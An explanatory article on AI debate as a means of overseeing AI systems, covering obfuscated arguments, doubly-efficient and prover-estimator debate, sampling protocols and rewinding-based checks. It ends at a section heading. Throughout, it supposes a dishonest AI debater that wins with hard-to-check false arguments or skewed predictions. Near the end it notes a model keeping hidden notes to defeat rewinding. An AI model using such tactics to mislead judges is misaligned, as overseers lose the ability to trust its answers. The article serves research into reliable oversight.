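Several readers questioned the finding in the comments on *Debate update*. One was surprised that an expert could so often construct a false argument that an equally good expert couldn't fault. The reader wondered whether this was specific to physics and asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts. The team replied that it hadn't done so systematically and would welcome such experiments. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, since AI systems might be better than people at building obfuscated arguments.

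Another reader doubted that most bad arguments work this way, because people in political and religious disputes usually defend worldviews that are nearly self-consistent, and each side has an answer to every objection. This may be true of human disputes, but it is weak evidence about trained debaters. Training reinforces whatever wins, so a type of argument that is rare among people could become common if it wins debates.

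The primality example is open to objection. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so Alice should be able to find any mistake in it, and her failure to find one is good evidence that there is none. Bob's failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists, because factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano accept this objection and don't expect the example to cause trouble in a real debate. For their physics arguments, though, they knew of no similar way to show the judge which side should have been able to find a flaw.

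Penalising debaters for not knowing doesn't remove this difficulty. If a debater who alleges a flaw must locate it or lose, a dishonest debater wins with any obfuscated argument, because the opponent can't find the flaw. If the argument's author instead loses whenever the opponent alleges a hidden flaw, every long honest argument loses too.

A more selective penalty would apply only to debaters who claim knowledge they don't have. In the primality case, Bob could test for this by multiplying two large primes of his own choosing and asking a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the product. If she claimed to know, he could use the primes to expose her. But if she admitted that she didn't know, Bob would have to convince the judge that the new number is as hard to factor as the old one. It is also unclear how he could invent a matching physics problem with a hidden flaw that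 only he knows about.

One commenter proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they were concerned that an expert's suspicion often rests on experience that is hard to defend in a debate, such as a feeling that a certain approach makes a problem messy. On AXRP, Barnes said that an argument about forces in mechanics might look suspicious to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge is usually in that position.

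The problem also arises without an opponent. In iterated distillation and amplification, a method Christiano proposed earlier, a person splits a task into parts and passes them to copies of an AI model. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with harder tasks. The researchers told a commenter that this method has its own version of obfuscation, in which some of the parts are questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The final answer may then be wrong, and people can't always tell a bad split from a good one without working through the entire tree of questions.

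A last suggestion was that both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate starts, so that each could search the other's for contradictions and unsupported statements. The researchers replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

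## What does it cost to write out the whole argument?

If Alice has to write down every step of her argument, Bob can check them one by one until he finds a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate and calculated how much work it requires.

The name refers to two limits on computation. An honest debater must be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge must be able to judge the debate with far less. The dishonest debater has no limit. The 2018 proposal put no limit on the honest debater either, so it allowed rules under which the honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution.

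### One question about a contract

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI model that drafts a law or a contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. What counts as right depends on how people would read it. Having experts read an entire contract to give feedback on a single training example would be far too expensive.

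A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, adds the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few key phrases in those laws gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. As a remedy, the post proposes involving an opponent who knows the law as well as Moses did.

Suppose that checking a contract takes T steps. Some are mechanical, such as looking up a defined term. Others require human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause covers subcontractors. The debaters use cross-examination, as they would on a circuit. Alice writes out all T steps and predicts the human answer for each step that requires judgement. The judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, which takes at most one query for human judgement.

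Bob can redo every step himself, so he never has to guess which part of the argument to attack. This rules out obfuscated arguments like the one about RSA-2048, because Alice would have to write out about 10^308 divisions.

An honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, where T is the number of steps. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript. For a million steps, that is roughly 20 million operations. The human still answers only one query, even if the contract becomes ten times as long.

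However, that one query may be long, because the judge has to see everything that the disputed step depends on. In a contract, a clause on page 80 may use a definition from page 3 and an exception from page 41. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope to show a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract. This works only if each judgement depends on a few sentences, since the rater would have to read the whole contract if a judgement depended on all of it.

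An honest Alice must also predict human answers almost perfectly, because a single mistake is enough for Bob to win. Suppose a contract requires 10,000 judgements and she has a 99.9% chance of predicting each one correctly. If her errors are independent, her chance of making no mistakes is about one in 22,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be attributing too much power to AI systems, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

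### Writing less by halving the computation

Alice can write much less if the debaters use the halving trick from the PSPACE result. She gives only the memory state at each midpoint, and Bob picks which half to contest. When one step is left, the judge checks it with at most one human query.

Halving the disputed part until one step remains takes about log T rounds, or 20 for a million steps. Alice runs the computation once and looks up the memory states she needs. Bob reruns the disputed part in each round, and since that part keeps halving, he runs fewer than 2T steps in total. Both therefore stay within the time limit of T log T.

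The judge has to read every memory state that Alice gives. If the memory holds 10,000 bits, the judge reads about 200,000 bits, while the full transcript has a million entries. But if the memory holds a million bits, the judge must read 20 million, far more than the full transcript. Halving therefore suits long calculations that need little memory. A review that keeps notes on hundreds of studies better suits the first protocol, in which the judge reads only the disputed step and what it depends on.

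A single untrusted AI system could in principle prove the result of such a computation without an opponent. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best method known for this can't handle human judgements, and the time it requires of the judge grows with the square of the memory the computation uses.

### When people disagree

So far, each question has had one correct human answer. But people often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model human judgement as a random process, in which the answer depends on who is asked.

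In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and gives the debaters a plan. They must search the literature for randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. They then do the statistical analysis and examine why the results differ between studies.

Readers may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Alice predicts the share who would say yes, for instance 75%. The debaters then settle the step by drawing a random number together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is at most 0.75, the debate treats the study as flawed. One honest debater is enough to make the draw fair, because adding any number to a random one in this way gives another random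 number.

Bob can object at any step. If he does, the judge puts the question to many human raters, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her prediction. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step decides the debate. An honest Alice with a correct claim and an honest Bob facing an incorrect claim each win at least 60% of the time. Raising this to 99% by majority vote would take about 130 debates.

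In this version, the debaters can't challenge the researcher's plan. If the plan overlooks a common flaw in caffeine studies, Alice can follow it perfectly and still reach a bad conclusion. In another version, the researcher provides only the question, and Alice proposes a plan and justifies each part before carrying it out. Bob can attack the justification as well. The theorem then assumes that the honest debater already has a good plan, so the stated amount of work excludes finding one.

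### The constant K

Alice could skew her predictions slightly at every step, always in her own favor. Whether this changes the result depends on a constant that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call K. If the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every human question, the chance that the whole computation ends in "yes" shifts by less than K points.

They contrast an average with a parity check, which asks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose everyone would answer "no" to all 1,000 questions in a survey. If each question instead has a 0.1% chance of a stray "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers rises from zero to only 0.1%, but the chance of an odd number of them rises from zero to 43%. K is about 1 for the average and about 1,000 for the parity check.

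Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that computing something as fragile as the parity check is hardly meaningful, since any real survey contains small errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a similar argument to justify doing without the second debater. A judge can efficiently check a single AI system's work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If the result depends on every answer, the judge would have to check them all, because there is no opponent to point out the error. The paper's motivation is that debate assumes two equally able AI models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic.

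In the noisy version of debate, the number of human queries grows with K². Alice can slightly misstate her predictions, so the judge must check them to within a margin proportional to 1/K to keep the total effect small. As in a poll, halving that margin takes four times as many responses, so doubling K quadruples the number of queries.

Without debate, people could answer every human question in the computation, which takes at most T queries. Debate therefore saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. For a computation of a million steps, the square root is 1,000, so the parity check on 1,000 answers would save nothing even if the other constants were small.

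### Twenty million judgements

The other constants are large. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number, and has the judge collect 192 × d² × log 100 human answers when Bob objects. For K = 1, d is 150, and with natural logarithms the number of answers is

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

Natural logarithms are the right choice here because they make the proof's bound on the judge's error exactly one in fifty, as the proof requires. At one minute per answer, a single objection would take about 165 years of full-time work.

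The number is so high because the judge accepts Alice's prediction only if it is within 1/(4d) of the raters' answers, which is 1/600 at K = 1. If Alice predicts that 75% of people would call a caffeine study flawed, she wins only if the raters' share is between about 74.83% and 75.17%. A poll of 100 people has a typical error of about four percentage points, so it could catch Alice if the true share were 30%, but not if she shifted every prediction by one point.

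With these constants, the noisy protocol saves human effort at K = 1 only if the computation requires more than 20 million human judgements. If it requires a billion, K can be at most about 7. A smaller K doesn't help much, because the formula still gives 2.2 million answers when K is one third. Below one third, human judgement barely matters, because no change in people's answers could turn a clear "yes" (a probability above two thirds) into a clear "no" (below one third).

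The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024 has the same constants as the 2023 preprint, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) repeats them. The researchers also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That version has different constants, which the researchers advise readers to trust if in doubt. According to the description of the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only human queries as time. It therefore supports the theorem but doesn't confirm the figure of 20 million.

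These constants were not optimised, and the proof would work with much smaller ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees the same accuracy with a sixth of the answers. The proof also works with d = 50K instead of 150K, which reduces the number of answers by another factor of nine. Together, these changes reduce the number at K = 1 to about 370,000 answers per objection. This is still far too many for a single debate, and it grows with K².

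| Protocol | What Alice writes | Work for each honest debater | Human queries per debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | all T steps | about T log T | at most 1 |
| Halving | about log T memory states | about T log T | at most 1 |
| Noisy judge | a prediction and an outcome for each of T steps | about K² × T log T | about 20 million × K² if Bob objects |

The debaters also do more work in the noisy version. In the proof, an honest debater estimates each probability by simulating many human answers, about 80 million per step for a million steps and K = 1. A language model might be able to state the probability directly, but the proof requires an honest Alice to be accurate to within about 0.08 percentage points. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" when he announced the Lean proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

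### When the argument is too long to write

Even with a perfectly consistent judge and a single human query, Alice must write out T steps that people can check. T can be enormous even when the AI system's own computation is short. For example, an AI model might answer a medical question at once using a pattern it learned in training, but the only justification people could check might involve going back through much of the training data.

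*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that an AI's computation should have a human-checkable version that is at most polynomially longer, in response to the objection that some AI computations have no such version. The argument relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The post applies this thesis to human judgement and AI reasoning because both are computations.

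But polynomial growth can still be impractical. The post gives the example of a shortcut that takes the AI system only T^(1/100) steps, where T is the number of steps in the version that people can check. If the shortcut takes ten steps, T is 10^100. The theorem still applies, but honest debaters would need about T log T time, which is more work than any computer could do.

A smaller gap can still matter. If T is the square of the number of steps the AI system takes, a system that takes a million steps gives a T of a trillion. The debaters would then need about 40 trillion operations to check the system's answer.

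Recursive debate seems like a natural way to avoid this. Alice could write her argument in steps that AI systems understand but people don't, and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If she has 1,000 such steps and each takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify, the full version has a million steps, but she writes only 2,000. With one more level of the same size, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

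This saving depends on Bob knowing which step to dispute. In the original protocol, he can check every step by predicting what a person would say. In the recursive version, Alice can fill her argument with claims that neither debater can check, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. Bob may then have to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million.

The post considers where else Bob could use the test from the factoring case, in which he gives a fresh copy of Alice a problem he has secretly solved. The test fails when making a problem with a known solution is as hard as solving one. This is true of some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse. The post leaves open which problems allow the test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to recursive debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator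 Debate*.

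## Which arguments can be checked by sampling a few subclaims?

In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob loses if he can't identify the false subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, he only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Alice can no longer use it to win.

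### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. Suppose Alice is an AI system that has written a large one and claims that the code works. Bob first gives a probability that she is right, for instance 30%. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the disputed claim into subclaims.
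3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the disputed claim in the next round.

A program scores each round by comparing Bob's new probabilities with his old one. Suppose Alice offers ten tests of her code, and under the agreed rule the code works if at least six of them are reliable evidence. If Bob thinks each test is 90% likely to be reliable, independently of the others, those estimates imply a 99.8% chance that the code works, which contradicts the 30% he started with. Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she said 30% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high.

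Bob can avoid the contradiction by giving the tests low probabilities too. Alice then picks a test she knows is reliable, and Bob faces the same problem one level down. After the last split, a person answers the remaining question, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that answer. In the paper's example of a dispute over a pull request, the last question is which version of a software library the production system uses. A person can check this without reading the code.

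The sensitivity ρ determines how fast the stakes rise from round to round. In this protocol, ρ measures how much errors in the subclaims' probabilities can grow in the main claim's probability. If ρ is 4 and each of Bob's subclaim probabilities is off by at most one percentage point, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by at most four points.

In a debate with ρ = 4 and three splits, the rules multiply Alice's gains and losses by 1/64 in the first round, 1/16 in the second, 1/4 in the third and 1 at the human question. She also receives an opening bonus of up to 1/256, which increases with the probability Bob first assigns to her answer.

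Suppose Alice is right, but Bob gives her claim a probability of 0%. This saves him the bonus of 1/256. But his first probability is off by 100 percentage points, so to stay consistent he must be off by at least 25 points on some subclaim. One level down, he must be off by at least 6.25 points, and at the human question by at least 1.56. The stakes quadruple at each level, so he loses at least 1/64 wherever the lie is exposed, which is more than he saved by not telling the truth.

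### What happens when Alice is wrong

In the earlier example, Alice claims that a huge composite number is prime and that none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which range contains the smaller of its two prime factors, so he gives each of her ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it. Bob gave a 90% chance that this range had no factor, and the right answer was 100%, so he is off by ten points. If she splits that range into ten again, he can spread the remaining doubt over the new ranges, and his error falls to one point. After six splits, his error is one in a million, so Alice earns almost nothing even though Bob never had to find the factor.

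Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare such an argument to a pull request that puts all the logic into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are. A reviewer would be unable to name a specific bug but could still correctly say that the code probably fails somewhere.

The general proof shows that there is always a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. It starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice can exploit a difference between his probabilities and the true answers, the proof adjusts his probabilities to remove it. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed, so the final Bob is of limited size. But nobody can carry out this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. Training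 would have to find such a Bob some other way.

Bob may also need a lot of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes his effort as comparable to Alice's, but that assumes the number of subclaims, q, is a small constant. In the corrected proof, the bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3q) because he has to keep track of every combination of answers. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^89 for 99.

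The guarantee for wrong answers is also an average over many questions. With three splits and ρ = 4, Alice's average reward against a good Bob is at most 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. If she always answers correctly and has suitable arguments, she earns at least 1/256 per question. A developer could therefore use her average reward to check whether training has worked, but only if Bob plays close to his best, since a high reward against a weak Bob proves little.

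### Why some true arguments fail

The same ten-way split also shows a drawback of the protocol. Suppose this time that the number is prime. A dishonest Bob says it is composite and gives each of Alice's ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities for a composite number. Alice knows that all ten ranges are free of factors, but the error she can expose is only ten percentage points after the first split, one point after the second, and one in a million after the sixth.

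If every subclaim must be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, which is 10 here. Under rules designed for ρ = 4, Bob's lie about the prime would gain him about 1/16,000 through the bonus and lose him only a millionth, so he would profit from lying. Rules designed for ρ = 10 would make the lie unprofitable, but they would shrink Alice's reward for honesty to one ten-millionth. Detecting such a small reward during training would take an enormous number of debates.

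A true argument therefore has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. The same claim may have both stable and unstable arguments. To argue that a number is prime, Alice could use the Miller–Rabin test, which an odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of the possible test values. If Alice falsely says that her number passes for every value, a single random check exposes her at least 75% of the time. This argument has a ρ of at most 4/3.

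The researchers have changed the definition of stability since 2025. The first version of the paper required errors to shrink from one level to the next. In its main theorem, if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims were off by less than ten points, his probability for the main claim had to be off by less than five. This definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given his answers to the earlier ones. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the theorem. The new version uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

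In general, we can't make errors measured this way shrink, because Bob can correlate them. He can say there is a 10% chance that all the subclaims are false and a 90% chance that all are true. If all are true, his probability for each subclaim is off by ten points, and so is his probability for the main claim. The smallest possible ρ for a claim that depends on its subclaims is therefore 1. The correction makes explicit how depth weakens the reward for honesty, which now falls by a factor of ρ with every split.

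Stability matters only for accepting true claims. If Alice defends a false claim with an unstable argument, Bob can still hold her reward close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If a developer used the protocol on questions whose correct answers lack stable arguments, the AI system would earn no reward for answering correctly, but it wouldn't be rewarded for lying.

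No one yet knows how often true claims have stable arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving pointed to claims with many independent pieces of evidence, where a majority vote can be right even if some of the pieces are wrong. The judge needs some reason to believe that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty dataset count as one piece of evidence, and a person who sees only their summaries may not notice the shared dataset.

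Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of unstable arguments, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* expresses the hope that most questions divide neatly into precise ones, like those in mathematics, and fuzzy ones that rest on noisy evidence. Debaters could then supply computer-checked Lean proofs for the precise ones and use debate for the rest. Contracts don't fit this division well, because their meaning depends on human judgement but a single comma can change the outcome.

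### Barnes's criticism

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments five years earlier, commented on the 2025 post that she was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving replied that he agreed and that he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation.

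Jacob Pfau, who worked on the 2025 safety case sketch for debate, asked Barnes why she was unmoved. He suggested she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only the acceptance of true claims, or might consider the proof of a good Bob too weak to matter in practice. Barnes confirmed the first explanation. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to distinguish honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and she said the new protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020.

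This criticism is correct for those examples. The protocol treats a true argument by trial division exactly as it treats a false one. The 2025 result still offers something beyond ignoring suspicious arguments, because the scoring determines which arguments are suspicious, so the judge doesn't have to.

Barnes saw two ways debate could still succeed. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater usually has a short, stable alternative. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a protocol could detect when the debaters would know where any flaw was. For example, a mathematician defending a long proof might quickly notice a false lemma, whereas nobody can point to the range that contains a factor of a huge number. Prover-estimator debate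 doesn't make this distinction.

Pfau proposed a way to test how common stable arguments are. Only the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they debate whether it uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

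Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes equally able debaters, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob might also need access to Alice's thoughts or context. The guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger model than Bob.

### Sampling one of 99 papers

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of stable arguments, in which Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. Their example is the AI agent that does social science research. Alice claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and the agreed rule is that it counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers. The debate then goes as follows:

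1. Alice marks each paper as supporting the claim or not. Her marks must imply her answer under the agreed rule, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity ρ of this split. If it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, he objects and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, he picks a paper at random, and Alice has to defend her mark for it in the next round.
4. After the last split, a person answers the leaf question. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

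If Alice marks 66 papers as supporting the claim and the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her marks are wrong. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a wrong one. The sensitivity, ρ, is the inverse of this chance, or about 4.

If Alice marks only 50 papers as supporting the claim, one wrong mark is enough to reverse the result. Bob has a one in 50 chance of finding it, and ρ is 50. With ρ limited to 4, Alice would lose at once, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because people use fuzzy judgements to decide which papers count, so a conclusion that depends on every paper deserves suspicion.

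The definition also covers rules under which some subclaims matter more than others. Bob assigns each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, and picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is wrong, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

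For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if one large trial is sound and at least half of 98 small studies are too. Alice says that all 99 are sound. A single error about the large trial would reverse the conclusion, so that trial gets a weight of 1. Reversing it through the small studies would take 50 errors, so each of them gets a weight of 1/50. The weights add up to 2.96, so Bob should check the large trial about a third of the time and spread the rest of his checks evenly over the small studies.

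Both sides accept at the start that a majority of papers settles the question, and they can't debate this rule even though published papers as a group may be biased. The protocol also assumes that the judge can tell whether a split is valid. If Alice leaves 30 unfavourable papers off her list, no amount of sampling from the list will reveal the omission.

### How many debates sampling takes

At greater depth, small differences in ρ have a large effect on Bob's chance of reaching a false leaf. Suppose each paper's soundness depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, and each of those on a majority of 99 more. The full tree then has 99³ = 970,299 leaf questions. If Alice has a two-thirds majority at every split, Bob follows an error to a false leaf with probability at least 1 in 64 (4³). If she has the narrowest majority each time, the chance may be only 1 in 125,000 (50³).

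| Papers said to support the claim | Wrong marks if the claim is false | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 99% chance of exposing a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | at least 49 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| 66 | at least 17 | about 4 | 64 | 293 |
| 56 | at least 7 | 8 | 512 | 2,356 |
| 50 | at least 1 | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |

In general, about ρ^d × log n debates reduce the chance of missing a false claim to 1/n, where n is the length of the question. The log n factor stays small. A 99% chance of exposing a false claim takes 4.6 × ρ^d debates, and a 99.99% chance takes 9.2 × ρ^d.

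These repetitions take human time, because each debate that reaches the end requires one human judgement. At five minutes per answer, 293 debates take one person about 24 hours, and 576,000 debates take about 24 years of full-time work. Answering every leaf question in the tree once would take 40 years. With the narrowest majorities, checking the 50 subclaims that Alice relies on at each split works better than running random debates, since it requires only 125,000 leaf questions and is certain to expose a lie.

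Even stable arguments take many debates to check when they are deep. With ρ = 4, a debate with ten splits has only about a one in a million chance of reaching a false leaf. If a developer raises the limit on ρ, Alice can use more of her true arguments, but each debate then provides weaker evidence.

Alice also has to judge 297 subclaims correctly over the three splits of a debate. The theorem allows her to ask people for help. If she asked one question per subclaim, 293 debates could require up to 87,000 additional human answers. The protocol therefore saves human effort only if Alice can already predict human judgements.

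Alice's predictions must also be very accurate. Suppose her main claim is true, but she marks one of 66 papers wrongly, an error that doesn't affect the conclusion. In each debate, Bob has a 1 in 66 chance of picking that paper, and Alice then has to defend a false claim for two more splits. With ρ = 4, she loses at least one in 16 such debates. If one lost debate is enough to reject the main claim, there is at least a 24% chance that her true claim is rejected over 293 debates. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an honest Alice who is right about every subclaim.

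### Can a better protocol use fewer judgements?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than repeated sampling if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, a judge needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d human answers, where ρ is now the lowest sensitivity of any split in the tree. The earlier bound of (1 − 2ε) × q^d is the special case in which every subclaim must be true. In the example with ρ³ = 64, any such protocol needs at least 52 answers for 90% reliability, and repeated sampling needs 147.

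As in that special case, the bound holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge choose the questions. If they ask ten questions, then however they choose them, there is some set of leaf answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and they have at most a 10 in 64 chance of asking about any answer in that set. If people's answers were different on exactly that set, the judge would usually see the same ten answers.

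This proof assumes that all the leaf questions are different. If the papers all used the same dataset, many branches might end in the same question about that dataset, and one answer would settle them all. The bound also applies only to one tree of subclaims. Alice may be able to defend the same claim with another tree that has a lower ρ, as she can with the Miller–Rabin test.

Another way around the bound would be to drop the assumption that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program's code, but a weaker assumption might help. For instance, if people's answers to related questions followed a known pattern, a few answers could reveal many others.

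The protocol also doesn't use what Bob knows. He doesn't have to judge whether a paper is sound, and in the example with 99 papers, a short program with a random number generator could replace him. If Bob knew which paper was flawed, he could pick it and settle the matter in one debate. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's abilities to get past the ρ^d limit.

### Why the two protocols differ as training games

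In the sampling protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other does. Bob uses the same method against every opponent, and an honest Alice with a stable argument wins against every strategy Bob might use. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, so if Alice answers a question wrongly, enough debates on that question will expose her.

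Bob has no such fixed method in prover-estimator debate. A good response exists for each way Alice might behave, but it may differ each time. In effect, Alice moves first and Bob adapts to her, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. If training changes Alice's behavior, Bob's earlier strategy may no longer be good enough, so the researchers suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

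The result is also weaker for individual questions. If Alice can answer all the subclaims for at least 99% of questions, and her arguments are stable for at least 99%, the corrected theorem implies that training to equilibrium leaves her wrong on fewer than 5% of questions. That error rate may be acceptable for a training signal, but it gives no assurance about a particular answer that a company wants to rely on.

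Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable, though they did not test this on AI models. But with ρ³ = 64, their protocol may leave a lie unpunished in 63 out of 64 debates, so a learning algorithm could need many debates to detect any difference in reward between honest and dishonest answers.

### Checking one AI system without an opponent

The judge may not need a second AI system if a random sampler can do Bob's job. *How to Avoid Debate* reaches this conclusion for robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. To claim that most don't, Alice has to misreport at least 17 of them. If the judge checks 25 papers at random, they will find a misreported one at least 99% of the time.

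Alice must not be able to change her answers after she learns which papers the judge will check. She therefore writes them all down first and sends the judge a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the list without revealing it. She then proves that the calculation gives her result if those answers are right. Finally, she reveals a random sample of about 1/ε answers, and the judge asks people the same questions. The cryptography protects against any cheater with realistic computing power.

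With this method, the judge still needs more checks as the tree gets deeper. If there are two-thirds majorities at all three levels of the earlier tree, changing 17³ = 4,913 leaf answers, about 0.5% of the total, can reverse the result. The judge then needs about 900 checks for a 99% chance of finding a false answer. Alice also has to answer all 970,299 leaf questions to write her list, whereas in the sampling debate she judges 297 subclaims at a time. The whole calculation must also be laid out in advance, while debaters can build their tree as they go.

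A more important difference is how the judge knows that a calculation is robust. In the sampling debate, Bob checks the sensitivity of Alice's marks himself, while the single-system method assumes that the true result is robust. If the true count is 50 papers to 49, Alice can reverse it with one false answer. Checking 25 papers at random would miss it about three quarters of the time, so the judge would have to know beforehand that the count isn't close.

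*How to Avoid Debate* also covers calculations that aren't robust, if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial. Any false version of the polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a single query is enough. According to the paper, any database can be encoded in this way. Nobody has shown that human judgement has such a structure.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with people's ability to restore an AI model to a saved state, which leaves the model with no memory of anything that happened after the save. Alice works out her full list of answers and the steps of the calculation, and the judge then saves her state. For each item the judge wants to see, the judge restores this state and asks for that item alone. Alice can't adapt one answer to another because she doesn't remember the other questions.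 The method resembles the 2019 idea of questioning separate copies of a debater, but the judge needs only one model.

The test used a small neural network that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, like the judge in the 2018 image experiment. The network stood in for human judgement. In each calculation, it guessed the digit from many random six-pixel views of one image, and the result was whether most of its guesses matched a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

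The judge needed about 76 queries to the network at every size. At 67 million views, the median was 80, which is 840,000 times fewer than a full count. The number hardly changes because it depends on what share of the guesses would have to change to reverse the result, and on how much certainty the judge wants. That share was typically about 31%, so each random check misses a false result with a probability of at most 69%, and the chance that 76 checks all miss it is below one in a trillion. For an error rate of 1%, 13 checks would be enough.

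Checking the result took fewer queries than counting the votes, but with 256 views it took the judge about 7,000 times as long. Checking was faster only from about seven million views, and at the largest size it took 12% of the time of a full count. The system that produced the proof took about 60 times as long as a full count. These comparisons treat each guess by the network as a table lookup that takes less than a billionth of a second. If each query were instead a question to a person, the saving in queries would outweigh the extra computing time.

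Guan and colleagues deliberately made the experiment favourable by selecting 50 images for which the majority vote was correct and at least 12.5% robust on a small sample. They calculated the exact robustness from the complete set of guesses, and a judge who had that set would not need the proof. The method confirms only that the votes were counted correctly, so if most of the network's guesses were wrong, the judge would receive a valid proof of the wrong digit.

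Rewinding also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't restore. A model that could write to an outside file could record each question and adapt its next answer. The judge therefore has to control every place the model can store information, which is much easier for a classifier in a sealed program than for an AI agent with internet access.

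## Which questions can no debate settle, however long it runs?

Better sampling, more debates and faster computers don't help if the judge has no way to check the fact that decides the question, though they can reduce the difficulties described so far.

### Evidence that the judge cannot see

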